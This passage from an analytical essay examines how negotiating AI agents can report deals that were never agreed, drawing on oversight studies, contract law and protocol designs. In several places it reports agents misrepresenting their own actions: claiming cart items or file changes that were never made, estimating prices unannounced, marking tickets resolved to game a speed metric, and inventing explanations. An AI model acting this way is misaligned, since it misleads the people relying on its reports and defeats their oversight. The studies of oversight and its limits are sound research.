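In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, reopen the requirements, run their own examples or question the agent.

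Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they caught one. When a check failed and a comment pointed out the problem, they readily recognised that the code was faulty.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Ana's report contains no equivalent of a failed check. If her agent has handled several purchases well, the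 experiment gives little reason to expect her to examine the next one closely.

Participants judged their effort more accurately than their results. They rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they caught the defect than on tasks where they missed it (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.49). They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught it (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. Python beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An experienced bike seller might therefore spot the missing battery price sooner than someone who uses agents a lot.

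Two mistakes in another study are closer to the ones in the bike sale. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza and some side dishes. The agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it. The participant could have looked at the cart, which held only two.

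In a different task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed. Ben's agent did much the same when it supplied €150 for the battery, except that the aquarium has a correct price that anyone could look up.

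In a second experiment, the researchers showed twelve participants tasks the agent had finished and asked whether its answers were right. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong in 39–65% of cases, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A reader would probably accept the bike conversation for the same reason, since an offer, a friendly reply and a plan to meet are what people expect to see in a sale.

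Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a third study, again with twelve people, participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

These results may be too pessimistic about the bike transcript, because it is so short. But Ana would have to notice that a message is missing, since none of the messages in the transcript is false in the way that a line of code can be wrong. Participants in the Magentic-UI study also struggled with absences, and asked for clearer signs of what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

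Ana would also have to open the transcript. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. An agent's report is one such output. Little is known about how often people check beyond the report in daily life. Most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and according to Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

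### False reports that users did discover

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI tools and agents for reports of agents handling tasks in ways their users did not expect. Using GPT-5.1 to sort the posts, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions, which the paper calls execution misrepresentation.

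The 10.3% is a share of reported failures, not the share of all tasks that agents misreport. Reddit users can only complain about a false report after they have discovered it, so a count of complaints leaves out everyone who is still fooled. Most of the posts also came from communities centred on coding, where users can inspect the work. In one account, an agent claimed to have finished changes to 15 files. There was no hint of a problem in the agent's report, but the user later found from the files that one was unchanged and that a new function was not used anywhere else in the program.

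In another complaint, which is closer to a negotiation, a company judged its customer-service agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent began marking them as resolved before customers had confirmed the fix. Like Ana's agent, it recorded an outcome without waiting for the other person's agreement. But the customers had not received a false report themselves, so anyone whose problem persisted could write in again.

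Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated execution misrepresentation among the failures that were both severe and hard to notice. People who said they had experienced a given failure rated it as easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but reported no experience of it. People may learn from experience what to look for, or some people in the second group may have experienced the failure without noticing it.

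Overly positive agents hardly registered as a problem. When the researchers asked participants to recall a time an agent had let them down, nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of this behavior said they had experienced it. If Ana is used to cheerful reports, she is unlikely to treat one as a warning sign.

### Asking the agent for an explanation

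A principal who becomes suspicious will probably start by questioning the agent, but an anecdote from November 2026 shows why that may not help. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) describes how investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs from an AI agent that did his grocery shopping. When Smith asked why, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the choice, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent then said it had added them for no reason.

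The agent correctly described the order as four cartons of 18, but it guessed at the explanation and dropped the guess as soon as Smith contradicted it. Smith could contradict it because he had written the list himself. If Ana asks why her report mentions Saturday, her agent may answer that Ben's agent confirmed the day, and she has no firsthand knowledge to check that answer against. Konishi could have told Hideyoshi what his reports left out, but an agent may have no record of where a detail came from.

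This is one man's screenshot of one conversation, so it shows only that such a guess can happen. Landymore treats it mostly as a joke about people who hand their errands to AI.

### Deals that expose the mistake quickly

The egg order also shows how quickly people discover some errors. Smith found out when the eggs arrived at his house. Many everyday deals work the same way. If the agents finish at noon and Ana cycles over at six, she and Ben will discover every important difference when she arrives. Ben may have turned down another buyer in those six hours, and Ana will have wasted one trip. They can then settle the price of the battery themselves, probably faster than their agents could.

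For small purchases like this, checking every transcript may be more trouble than a false report. The risk is greater when weeks pass between the report and the delivery, when the work comes in stages, or when people have to spend money before they meet. When payment is automatic and quick, people discover a wrong price only after the money has gone.

Even a quick handover exposes only disagreements about the terms that come up during it. Ana and Ben could agree on €1,000 at the door, but if Ana's agent had also told her that she could return the bike within a month, she would still believe that on the way home.

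## Is anyone bound when the two reports differ?

Ben's agent told him he would get €1,050 for the bike and battery, but it never told Ana's side. That decides most disputes of this kind, because a contract is formed by what the two sides communicate to each other, and an agent's report goes only to its own principal. A judge would start with the four messages between the agents and turn to the reports later, if at all.

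The reports may still be evidence of how each side understood the messages. A report can also become part of the negotiation if a principal sends it to the other side. If Ana forwards hers to Ben and he answers "Yes, that's right", they have probably made a contract on the terms in her report, whatever their agents wrote.

### What counts as a yes

A contract normally needs a definite offer and an acceptance that matches it. Under section 145 of the German Civil Code (in the English translation from Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice), people are bound by their offers unless they have ruled that out. Under section 150, an acceptance that changes the terms is a rejection and a new offer. If Ben's agent had answered "Yes, but the battery is €150 extra", Ana's offer would have lapsed and her agent would have had a new one to consider. The actual reply was not an acceptance, and it named no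 price, so it was not a counter-offer either.

Judges generally ask what the words would have meant to a reasonable person who received them, not what the sender privately intended. In *Field-Martin Company v. Fruen Milling* (1941), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that a contract requires both sides to show their assent, and that there can be a contract even if their minds never meet. German law takes a similar approach. According to teaching notes from Saarland University, the parties' declarations must match when read from the recipient's point of view, even if their intentions differ.

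If Ben's agent clearly accepts €900 for everything, Ben normally can't get out of the deal by producing a brief that Ana never saw. He also can't demand €150 that appears only in his brief and his agent's report.

### When the two sides mean different things

The classic case on misunderstanding is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, decided by the Court of Exchequer in 1864. A seller sued buyers who had refused a cargo of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and one had sailed in October and the other in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship, while the seller had offered them only cotton from the December one. The court held that this was a valid defense.

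The seller's side had argued that an intention has no effect unless someone states it when the contract is made. Mellish, the buyers' barrister, replied that the wording was ambiguous because there were two ships, so there was no *consensus ad idem*, or meeting of minds. In the text of the case in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, that phrase is part of Mellish's argument, though lawyers often quote it as the ruling. The judges decided only whether the buyers' story would be a defence if it were true, not which ship anyone had meant.

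US law has a more detailed rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which is an influential summary of case law, not a statute. Under Section 20, as printed in Open Casebook's *Formation*, parties who attach materially different meanings to what they said have not agreed if neither knew or had reason to know what the other meant, or if both knew or both had reason to know. If only one side knew what the other meant, the unaware side's meaning prevails. Section 201, in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, extends this to a party that merely had reason to know. The Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has applied the rule for equally unaware parties to a formal offer to end a lawsuit.

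In the variation with two spare batteries, the outcome would therefore depend on what each side had reason to know. If Ben's advertisement showed only the newer battery, Ana has probably bought that one, because she had no reason to suspect that there was another and Ben had reason to know which one she meant. A court could then hold Ben to the sale even though the two sides never had the same battery in mind. If the advertisement showed both batteries and neither side had reason to know which one the other meant, there is probably no sale, as with the two ships.

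The rule also applies to the phone call in which Ana asks "Do we have a deal?" and Ben says yes. That exchange binds neither of them, because Ana means €900 for everything, Ben means €1,050, and neither has reason to know that the other has a different deal in mind. The two principals could still make a contract themselves on the call, even though their agents failed to. If Ana instead says "€900 with the battery, Saturday at ten" and Ben agrees, they have a contract on those terms from that moment.

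### Is there a sale of the bike alone?

The only offer was for the bike and battery together, which weakens any argument from Ben that the agents at least agreed on €900 for the bike and left only the battery open.

Ana's better argument would be that a reasonable buyer would take "Wonderful, see you then" as acceptance of her whole offer. But a friendly sign-off is weak evidence that the seller had dropped the point about the battery.

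Under section 154 of the German code, no contract exists in case of doubt until the parties have agreed on every point that any of them said needed agreement. Ben's agent had said that the price of the battery needed agreement. Under the same section, a partial agreement isn't binding even if somebody has recorded it. So Ana and Ben most likely have no contract.

Section 155 covers a hidden gap, where the parties believe they have concluded a contract but have not agreed on some point. Whatever they did agree on still applies if they would have made the contract even without settling that point. The bike sale doesn't fit neatly under either section, since the gap is obvious in the transcript but Ana and Ben both believe they have a deal. Neither of them is bound under either section. Ana would not have paid €900 for the bike alone, and Ben would not have sold the bike and battery together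 for €900, so they would not have gone ahead without settling whether the battery was included.

If the agents had clearly agreed on €900 for both items "this weekend", and the only difference was that one owner expected Saturday and the other Sunday, the sale would stand under section 155. Ana and Ben would hardly have abandoned it over the day. In the United States, section 204 of the Restatement would allow a court to supply a reasonable term if the rest of the bargain was definite enough to be a contract.

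US courts can sometimes fill in a price as well. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a manufacturer appoints a distributor before they have fixed every price. If they intended to be bound anyway, the law treats the deal as an agreement to sell at a reasonable price. Ana or Ben could ask a court to price the battery this way, but they would first have to show that the agents meant to close the sale and leave the price for later. The transcript suggests that the agents forgot about the price.

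| Situation | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| The four messages, with conflicting reports | No sale, because the battery price is open |
| Clear acceptance of "the spare battery", with two in Ben's garage | A sale if only one side had reason to know what the other meant, otherwise none |
| A clear deal for Saturday, which Ben's agent reports as Sunday | A sale for Saturday |
| The four messages, but both reports give €900 with battery, Saturday | Uncertain |

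The last case is hard because the law gives some weight to a shared understanding. Under section 201 of the Restatement, if both sides attach the same meaning to their words, that meaning applies. German judges must likewise look for the parties' true intention rather than stick to the literal wording. Matching reports could persuade a court that both sides read "Wonderful, see you then" as an acceptance. But the agents wrote the reports after the conversation and never exchanged them, so the reports cannot serve as the missing acceptance.

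### Contracts that no person has read

Many US states have had a rule for contracts between computer programs since around 2000. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap when it concluded, after its Project Deal experiment, that the legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" (Legal IT Insider, *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*).

The rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that states can adopt. Michigan's version, the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

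So Ben could not escape a clear acceptance just by proving he never read it. But the Act doesn't lower the standard for acceptance. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, ordinary law still determines the terms of such a contract. According to a document in the Alaska Legislature's files, the Act also leaves the substantive rules of contract unchanged. The open battery price would therefore be as much of an obstacle for two programs as for two people.

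The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law takes the same approach and goes further, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person cannot avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

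Countries can also add article 8, which stops the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If Ben's agent sold his bike for €9, Ana should realise that something had gone wrong. If it sold the bike and battery for €900 against his instructions, she probably would not realise, because the price is plausible and she cannot see those instructions.

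Whether anyone is bound can depend on whether the agent exceeded its authority. Under section 164 of the German Civil Code, a representative's declaration binds the principal when the representative acts within its power, but that section is about a person acting for someone else, and a program isn't a person. Legal IT Insider asks whether a brief interview, like those Anthropic used for Project Deal, authorises each particular purchase. It mentions a participant whose agent bought a snowboard the participant already owned. Under the Model Law, the seller could probably hold the buyer to that deal, unless the seller should have known about the mistake.

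Courts have also been unwilling to treat a chatbot as responsible for itself. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable to a customer for wrong information its chatbot had given him about bereavement fares. The tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation rather than contract. Ben's agent made its false statement about the €150 to Ben, not Ana, so the case gives Ana no claim against him over that report.

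### Whose knowledge counts?

The rules on misunderstanding depend on what each side knew, but Ana and Ben had not read the messages. The leading decision on knowledge in automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. He had set it to use a price of 10 bitcoin per ether if the exchange had too few orders for the program to calculate a normal price.

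In April 2017 the exchange Quoine failed to update part of its system after changing some passwords. Orders ran short, and Quoine began force-closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. B2C2's program sold those customers ether in 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 could not fairly exploit. The majority replied that the programs had worked as designed, so the question was what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The appeal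 judges accepted this finding, and the trades stood.

The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the *terms*. The judges compared this to a buyer who accepts an offer because a third person told him something false. The sale remains valid because the seller had no part in the falsehood. The comparison fits a case where the agents did reach a deal but one of them misreports it. If the agents settle on Saturday and Ben's agent tells him Sunday, Ana has done nothing wrong and can hold him to Saturday.

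It is much less clear how to apply the test of the programmer's knowledge to a language model. The Singapore judges limited the test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen chose 10 bitcoin himself, but no engineer decided that Ben's agent should write "Wonderful, see you then", and whoever trained the model knew nothing about Ben's bike. Ben knew what he wanted for the battery but not what the agents were saying about it. If only a person's actual knowledge counts, someone who never reads the messages might never know of any mistake. The judges considered a similar objection from two legal scholars, who feared the test would exempt users of algorithms from the rules on mistake.

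One solution is to ask what a reasonable person who had read the transcript would have realised. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, favoured a similar test. According to Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have let a court set aside a contract on the basis of what would be obvious to a reasonable person. Under such a test, Ana could not claim ignorance of the battery question, because her own agent had received the message that raised it.

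No court appears to have ruled yet on a case in which two language-model agents both reported a deal that neither had accepted. Newer rules are still mostly proposals. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) has since proposed standard terms for businesses, but the institute had not approved the May 2026 version. So it is unsettled whose knowledge counts, and whether a court would read an agent's friendly "Perfect!" as it would read the same word from a person.

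### Who pays for the missed alternatives?

If there is no contract, neither Ana nor Ben can claim the profit they would have made from the sale. They may still want compensation for the offers they turned down on Thursday, hers at €950 and his at €1,000.

Section 122 of the German code gives one way to measure such a loss. It applies, among other cases, when one side has relied on a declaration that the other cancels because of a mistake. Suppose Ben's agent had clearly accepted €900 by mistake, and a court let Ben withdraw. If Ana must now pay €1,050 for a comparable bike and battery, she has lost 1,050 − 950 = €100 by relying on the deal. Her compensation can't exceed what the deal was worth to her, which is 1,050 − 900 = €150, so she could recover the full €100. She would get nothing if she should have noticed the mistake.

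In the original bike sale, Ben has no acceptance to cancel, so section 122 is of little use to Ana. She could possibly rely on section 311 of the code, in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations*, which gives the parties certain duties to each other once negotiations begin. Ana would have to show that Ben's side broke such a duty by writing "Wonderful, see you then" while the price was open. Ben would point out that her agent had written "all set" first. In the United States, people can sometimes recover losses from relying on a promise even without a contract, but the transcript contains no clear promise to sell the battery for €900.

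Ana's stronger complaint may be against the company that provided her own agent, since she turned down the other bike because of that agent's report. Her claim would depend on what the company promised, whether its terms exclude liability and whether local law allows that exclusion. The company could reply that she could have read the four-message transcript but didn't. If she won, the starting point for damages would probably be the €100 she lost by turning down the other bike, since an accurate report would not have got her Ben's bike for €900.

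Ben could make a similar claim against his provider, but suing Ana's provider would be harder because he has no contract with it and never saw the report that misled her. UNCITRAL's Model Law does not settle these claims, since it leaves rules on the design and operation of automated systems to other law. Legal IT Insider lists the AI provider, the organisation that deploys the agent and the person who writes its instructions as candidates for liability, without choosing among them. Neither Ana nor Ben is likely to pay a lawyer to pursue a claim, because only €100 is at stake.

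## Which safeguards prevent or expose the mismatch?

A lawsuit would cost Ana and Ben more than the €100 at stake, so a safeguard is useful to them only if it works before the weekend. The easiest one to try is a better prompt. Making agents state their role in every message cut echoing to 9%, and instructions to repair misunderstandings raised the puzzle success rate in Hernandez and Wilson's study from 60.5% to 70.5%. But even with a better prompt, the model must still judge in every conversation whether anything is unresolved.

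The first four safeguards in the table leave the model less and less of that judgement. The last one, comparing the reports, works without any of the others.

| Safeguard | No acceptance at all | Two spare batteries | Real deal, one wrong report | Matching reports of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read the terms back | Usually exposed to the agents | Exposed only if someone describes the battery | Missed | Usually exposed to the agents |
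| Typed offers and acceptances | Exposed to the agents | Missed, unless the form identifies the battery | Missed | Exposed to the agents |
| One record that both sides confirm | Exposed to anyone who opens the record | Missed, unless the record identifies the battery | Exposed to anyone who opens the record | Exposed to anyone who opens the record |
| Software writes both reports from the record | Prevented | Missed, unless the record identifies the battery | Prevented | Prevented |
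| Software compares the two reports | Exposed | Missed if both name "the spare battery" | Exposed | Missed |

### Reading the terms back

In the bike sale, a read-back would take one message: "So that's €900 for the bike and the spare battery, collected on Saturday. Is that right?" But the answer may be unreliable, because an agent that replies "Wonderful" to "all set" might also reply "Yes!" to this. In the chess game, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted wrong proposals at about the rate of chance. It is safer for Ana's agent to ask Ben's agent to state the terms, because Ben's agent then has to write down a price for the battery.

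*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. In its game, two agents cross a four-by-four board and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. On the most relevant boards, each needs two chips from the other to reach the goal, and an agent that doesn't reach it scores nothing. The agents can promise to pay for each other's moves, but they can break those promises.

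In some games, the agents first negotiated a contract about which squares each would pay for. In the structured format, a separate model turned their conversation into a list, and the contract took effect only if both agents accepted the list. In the prose format, the conversation itself was the contract, and the separate model reread it before each move to decide whether it covered that square. Software carried out the payments in both formats.

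Both agents reached the goal in 79% of games with the confirmed list, 61% with no contract and 46% with the prose contract. The two contract formats were about equally generous, with agents using about 2.6 covered squares per game in each. That was too few, so agents still had to make further promises during the game. They proposed 3.0 of these per game with a list but only 1.4 with a prose contract. When agents declined to trade, they cited their contract as the reason in 94% of cases with prose and 74% with a list. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the prose contracts made agents rely too much on what they had already arranged. "All set for the weekend" may have had a similar effect on the agents in the bike sale.

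Another result suggests that some agreements failed once the agents saw them in writing. The negotiation was the same in both formats until the agents agreed. They formed a contract in 87% of games in the prose format, but in 80% when they also had to accept the list. In a version of the game where agents swapped chips directly, the figures were 89% and 73%. Some agents may have noticed terms they had never meant to accept. Others may have changed their minds, or the model that wrote the list may have made a mistake. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

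In one published negotiation, precise terms helped two copies of GPT-4.1 catch mistakes. One copy offered a red chip for a square, and the other pointed out that the square was blue. A later offer left out a red square on the other agent's route, and that agent noticed the omission. At the end, one agent listed all six payments and both wrote "agree". The agents had misread the board several times, but each offer named particular squares, so the other agent could check it.

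The game measures cooperation, not how accurately agents report to a principal. The models were fairly old, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per format.

### The bike sale in typed messages

A read-back still depends on an agent deciding to ask for one. In a typed protocol, agents choose from fixed kinds of message, and ordinary software tracks what each message does. For example, a simple protocol might require every offer to state the goods, the price and the day, and every acceptance to give the number of the other side's offer. An agent could confirm a deal only after such an acceptance, and the software would treat all other messages as chat.

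| Original message | In the typed protocol | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent offers €900 for the bike and battery | Offer 1; the form requires a day, so the agent enters Saturday | Offer 1 is open |
| "Great, we're close! I'd need to check the battery price" | Chat | Offer 1 is still open |
| "Perfect, all set for the weekend" | Confirmation of offer 1 | The software refuses it because nobody has accepted offer 1 |
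| "Wonderful, see you then" | Not sent | Offer 1 is still open |

The exchange stops at the third message. Ben's agent can now accept €900, reject it or counter with €1,050 for Sunday. Ana's limit is €900, so there will probably be no sale, but both owners find that out on Wednesday. On Thursday, Ana can consider the other bike at €950, and Ben can take the €1,000 offer.

If Ana's agent had sent "all set" as chat, the software would have delivered the message and left the offer open. The agent could still have told Ana that she had a bike, because typed messages determine whether there is a deal but don't control what an agent tells its principal.

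Strict protocols can also miss real agreements. In some games, copies of Claude 2 settled on the same terms but didn't both use the required phrase, so a strict protocol would record no deal. That mistake is usually less harmful than a false deal, because the agents can see that the offer is still open and try again.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues built at Microsoft. Customers' agents order from agents for restaurants and contractors. The agents can chat freely, but agreeing in chat, for example by writing "Perfect!", doesn't complete a purchase. A purchase requires two special types of message. The business's agent sends a proposal with items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent sends a payment that gives the proposal's ID.

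The researchers measured how much value customers got, so their results don't show how often the typed steps prevented a false deal. Even with those steps, one of Qwen3-14B's main failures in the seven runs they read was stopping before it had paid. The market would correctly show no purchase, but the agent might still tell its customer that dinner was on its way.

The proposals cover only items and their prices, so the agents can discuss a customer's other needs only in chat. A customer might need live music or outdoor seating, and in the experiment an order at a restaurant without it is worth nothing to them. A term with no field in the proposal can go wrong in the same way as the battery. Clear steps also didn't make the agents careful buyers. They accepted the first proposal so often that replying fast gave businesses a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than quality did.

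Two agents can also lose track of which stage the other has reached. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) offers a way to rule this out. A designer writes one plan for the whole exchange, using a language based on a standard notation for who sends what to whom. Software then turns the plan into a separate program for each agent. Each choice in the plan belongs to one agent, whose program sends the decision to the others.

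Bollig and colleagues use a small example to explain why that extra message is necessary. One agent tosses a coin until it lands tails, and another must take one step per toss. The second agent can't know when to stop unless the first tells it. In the bike sale, Ben's agent alone would choose whether to accept or refuse, and Ana's agent could reach the step "report a deal" only after receiving that choice.

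The researchers proved that programs made this way never get stuck waiting for each other, and a proof-checking program verified the proof. But the proof treats a model's output as unpredictable, so it doesn't rule out Ben's agent choosing "accept" when his brief told it to refuse.

### What current protocols record, and who signs

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through common standards, but these standards don't necessarily record acceptances. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes four main objects in version 1.0 of one such standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). An agent card describes an agent and how to reach it, a task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is the task's output. According to Google Cloud's *Task* documentation, a task has a status and can store its results and earlier messages.

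A2A could therefore keep the four bike messages together, which would help anyone investigating what happened. But none of the four objects is an acceptance, so a task could end with those messages in its history but no record of whether anyone had agreed. Agents can sign their cards, according to notes on the protocol by the Lossless Group. A signature helps Ana's agent establish which agent it is dealing with, but not what that agent agreed to. The A2A data model allows extensions, so developers could add signed acceptances if both sides supported the same extension.

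The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes much closer to providing a shared record. Google developed it for purchases from merchants and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would draw on AP2 for its own specifications. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a chain of documents.

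| Document | Who signs or issues it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant signs | The details of the purchase |
| Checkout mandate | The user signs, or the agent signs within limits the user has approved | Consent to that exact checkout |
| Checkout receipt | The merchant issues | Whether the merchant accepted the mandate |
| Payment mandate | The user or the agent, as above | Consent to pay for that checkout |
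| Payment receipt | The payment processor signs | Whether it accepted the payment mandate |

A hash links these documents. It is a short code that software calculates from a text, and any change to the text produces a different code. If Ana signed for a checkout at €900 and Ben's side produced one at €1,050, the codes wouldn't match and the software would reject it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how to use AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, adds a further link by having the signature on the buyer's side also cover the merchant's signature. The receipt contains the time, the mandate's hash and either an order number or an error, according to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*.

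AP2 also keeps language models away from the most sensitive steps. Users must give their approval on a screen that no language model controls, and every check must run in ordinary code. Users who won't be present for the purchase approve limits in advance, and the agent signs for a purchase within those limits.

The seller gets less protection. Ben could act as the merchant and have his agent assemble the checkout. AP2 makes the merchant responsible for the price but has no approval screen for him. If his agent signed a checkout for €900 with the battery, Ana could complete the purchase before Ben had seen it.

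The protocol also does not specify how long each side must keep the documents or how to use them to settle a dispute. Because AP2 deals with payments, it offers little to agents that only need to agree on a meeting date.

### Letting software write and compare the reports

A perfect record doesn't help Ana if she reads only her agent's message. Her agent could sign for €900 and then tell her €850. Software can remove this risk by filling in a fixed template with the goods, the price, the day and the time of acceptance from the record. For the typed version of the bike sale, it would write "No deal yet. Offer 1 is still open." The agent could add a comment, but it couldn't change the price or announce a deal.

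Nobody appears to have tested such reports in negotiations. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) provides indirect support by showing how much a small piece of ordinary code can improve on prompting. In the experiment, 15 copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small and fairly old model, tried to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Hostile agents joined the group and tried to keep the others from agreeing.

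According to classical theory, a group of *N* agents with *B* hostile members can always agree if they follow a suitable procedure and

N ≥ 3B + 1

With 15 honest agents, *N* is 15 + *B*, so agreement should be possible with up to seven hostile members. In one set of tests that used prompting alone, the honest agents agreed in only one of ten runs with two hostile members and in three of ten with four. The researchers then added a filter from the classical theory, which deletes the *B* lowest and *B* highest numbers before each agent sees them. With the filter, the agents agreed in all ten runs in both cases. In a separate test with no hostile agents, a filter that deleted six numbers from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%.

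The filter doesn't work for a sale between two people, because deleting the highest and lowest of two prices leaves nothing. The theory also requires a group of at least four, even when only one member is hostile. In addition, neither Ana nor Ben authorised a price in between. The division of labour still applies, with the model making proposals and code doing the mechanical part, such as copying the price correctly into a report.

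If the agents have no shared record, software can still compare their reports. Each agent could fill in just the goods, price and day it believes they agreed on, so the software wouldn't need the full text, which might reveal the most Ana would pay. Players did much the same when they divided books and hats in the game by Lewis and colleagues. Ana's €900 and Ben's €1,050 would trigger a warning within seconds.

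Comparing the two agents' reports misses false deals that match by chance. If each open term had a 50% chance of matching, 25% of false deals would get through with two open terms, but only about 3% with five. When the reports differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is right, if either is, so someone has to check the transcript.

### When the acceptance gets lost

Even a typed acceptance can get lost on the way. In computer science's Two Generals problem, two generals can win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture their messengers. One general sends "Attack at dawn" but won't attack without a confirmation. The other sends the confirmation but won't attack without knowing that it arrived.

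Sending more messages doesn't solve this. Suppose some plan guaranteed that both generals attack, and take the version that needs the fewest messages. If the last messenger is captured, the general who sent him can't tell, so he attacks anyway. Because the plan guarantees that both attack, the other general must attack too, even without that message. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used as few as possible.

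Agents can make the risk very small by resending an acceptance until they get a reply. If each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three copies of an acceptance is 0.01³, or one in a million. Each copy should carry the same offer number so that the software doesn't record them as separate sales.

A shared record helps because the parties can decide that a sale exists as soon as the acceptance is recorded, whatever either agent has heard since. But Ana might still not see the record in time to collect the bike.

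A mistake caused by a lost acceptance is usually easier to clear up than false consensus. Ben's agent reports a deal while Ana's agent is still waiting for an answer, so Ana's side has a reason to ask. Neither the proof by Bollig and colleagues nor the experiment by Anand and Pappas addresses lost messages, because both assume that messages arrive reliably.

### What a signed record can still get wrong

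Ana and Ben could both sign for "the spare battery" while thinking of different ones. Their signatures would prove only that they accepted the same words. A serial number or a photograph would settle which battery they meant, but the form needs a field for it, and its designer may not expect a seller to own two spare batteries.

A signed record can also contain a term the principal never wanted. Software can enforce Ana's €900 limit because she stated it. AP2's standard checkout limits cover the permitted merchants and items. If Ana said nothing about returns, her agent could sign for a sale with no right to return the bike, and every signature would be valid. She could catch this on an approval screen, although the oversight experiments suggest that many people would miss it.

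Agents that deal with other people by phone or email often have no common protocol. By email, Ana's agent can list every term, ask the seller to write them back, and report a deal only when the reply matches. On the phone, it can read the terms aloud and then send them in writing. Recording the call is a poor substitute, because a recording of the bike conversation would contain the same four vague remarks.

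### Would better models be enough?

One view is that these precautions will become unnecessary as models improve. A careful enough model would see that Ben's agent had asked about the battery and never accepted, and would report that the price was still open. Alkimi, which sells shared deal sheets, takes the opposing view that two separate records will diverge however good the models are.

The board game results give some support for relying on better models. The table shows the share of games in which both agents reached the goal, across all board types.

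| Model playing against itself | No contract | Confirmed list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Maverick | 95% | 94% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 86% |
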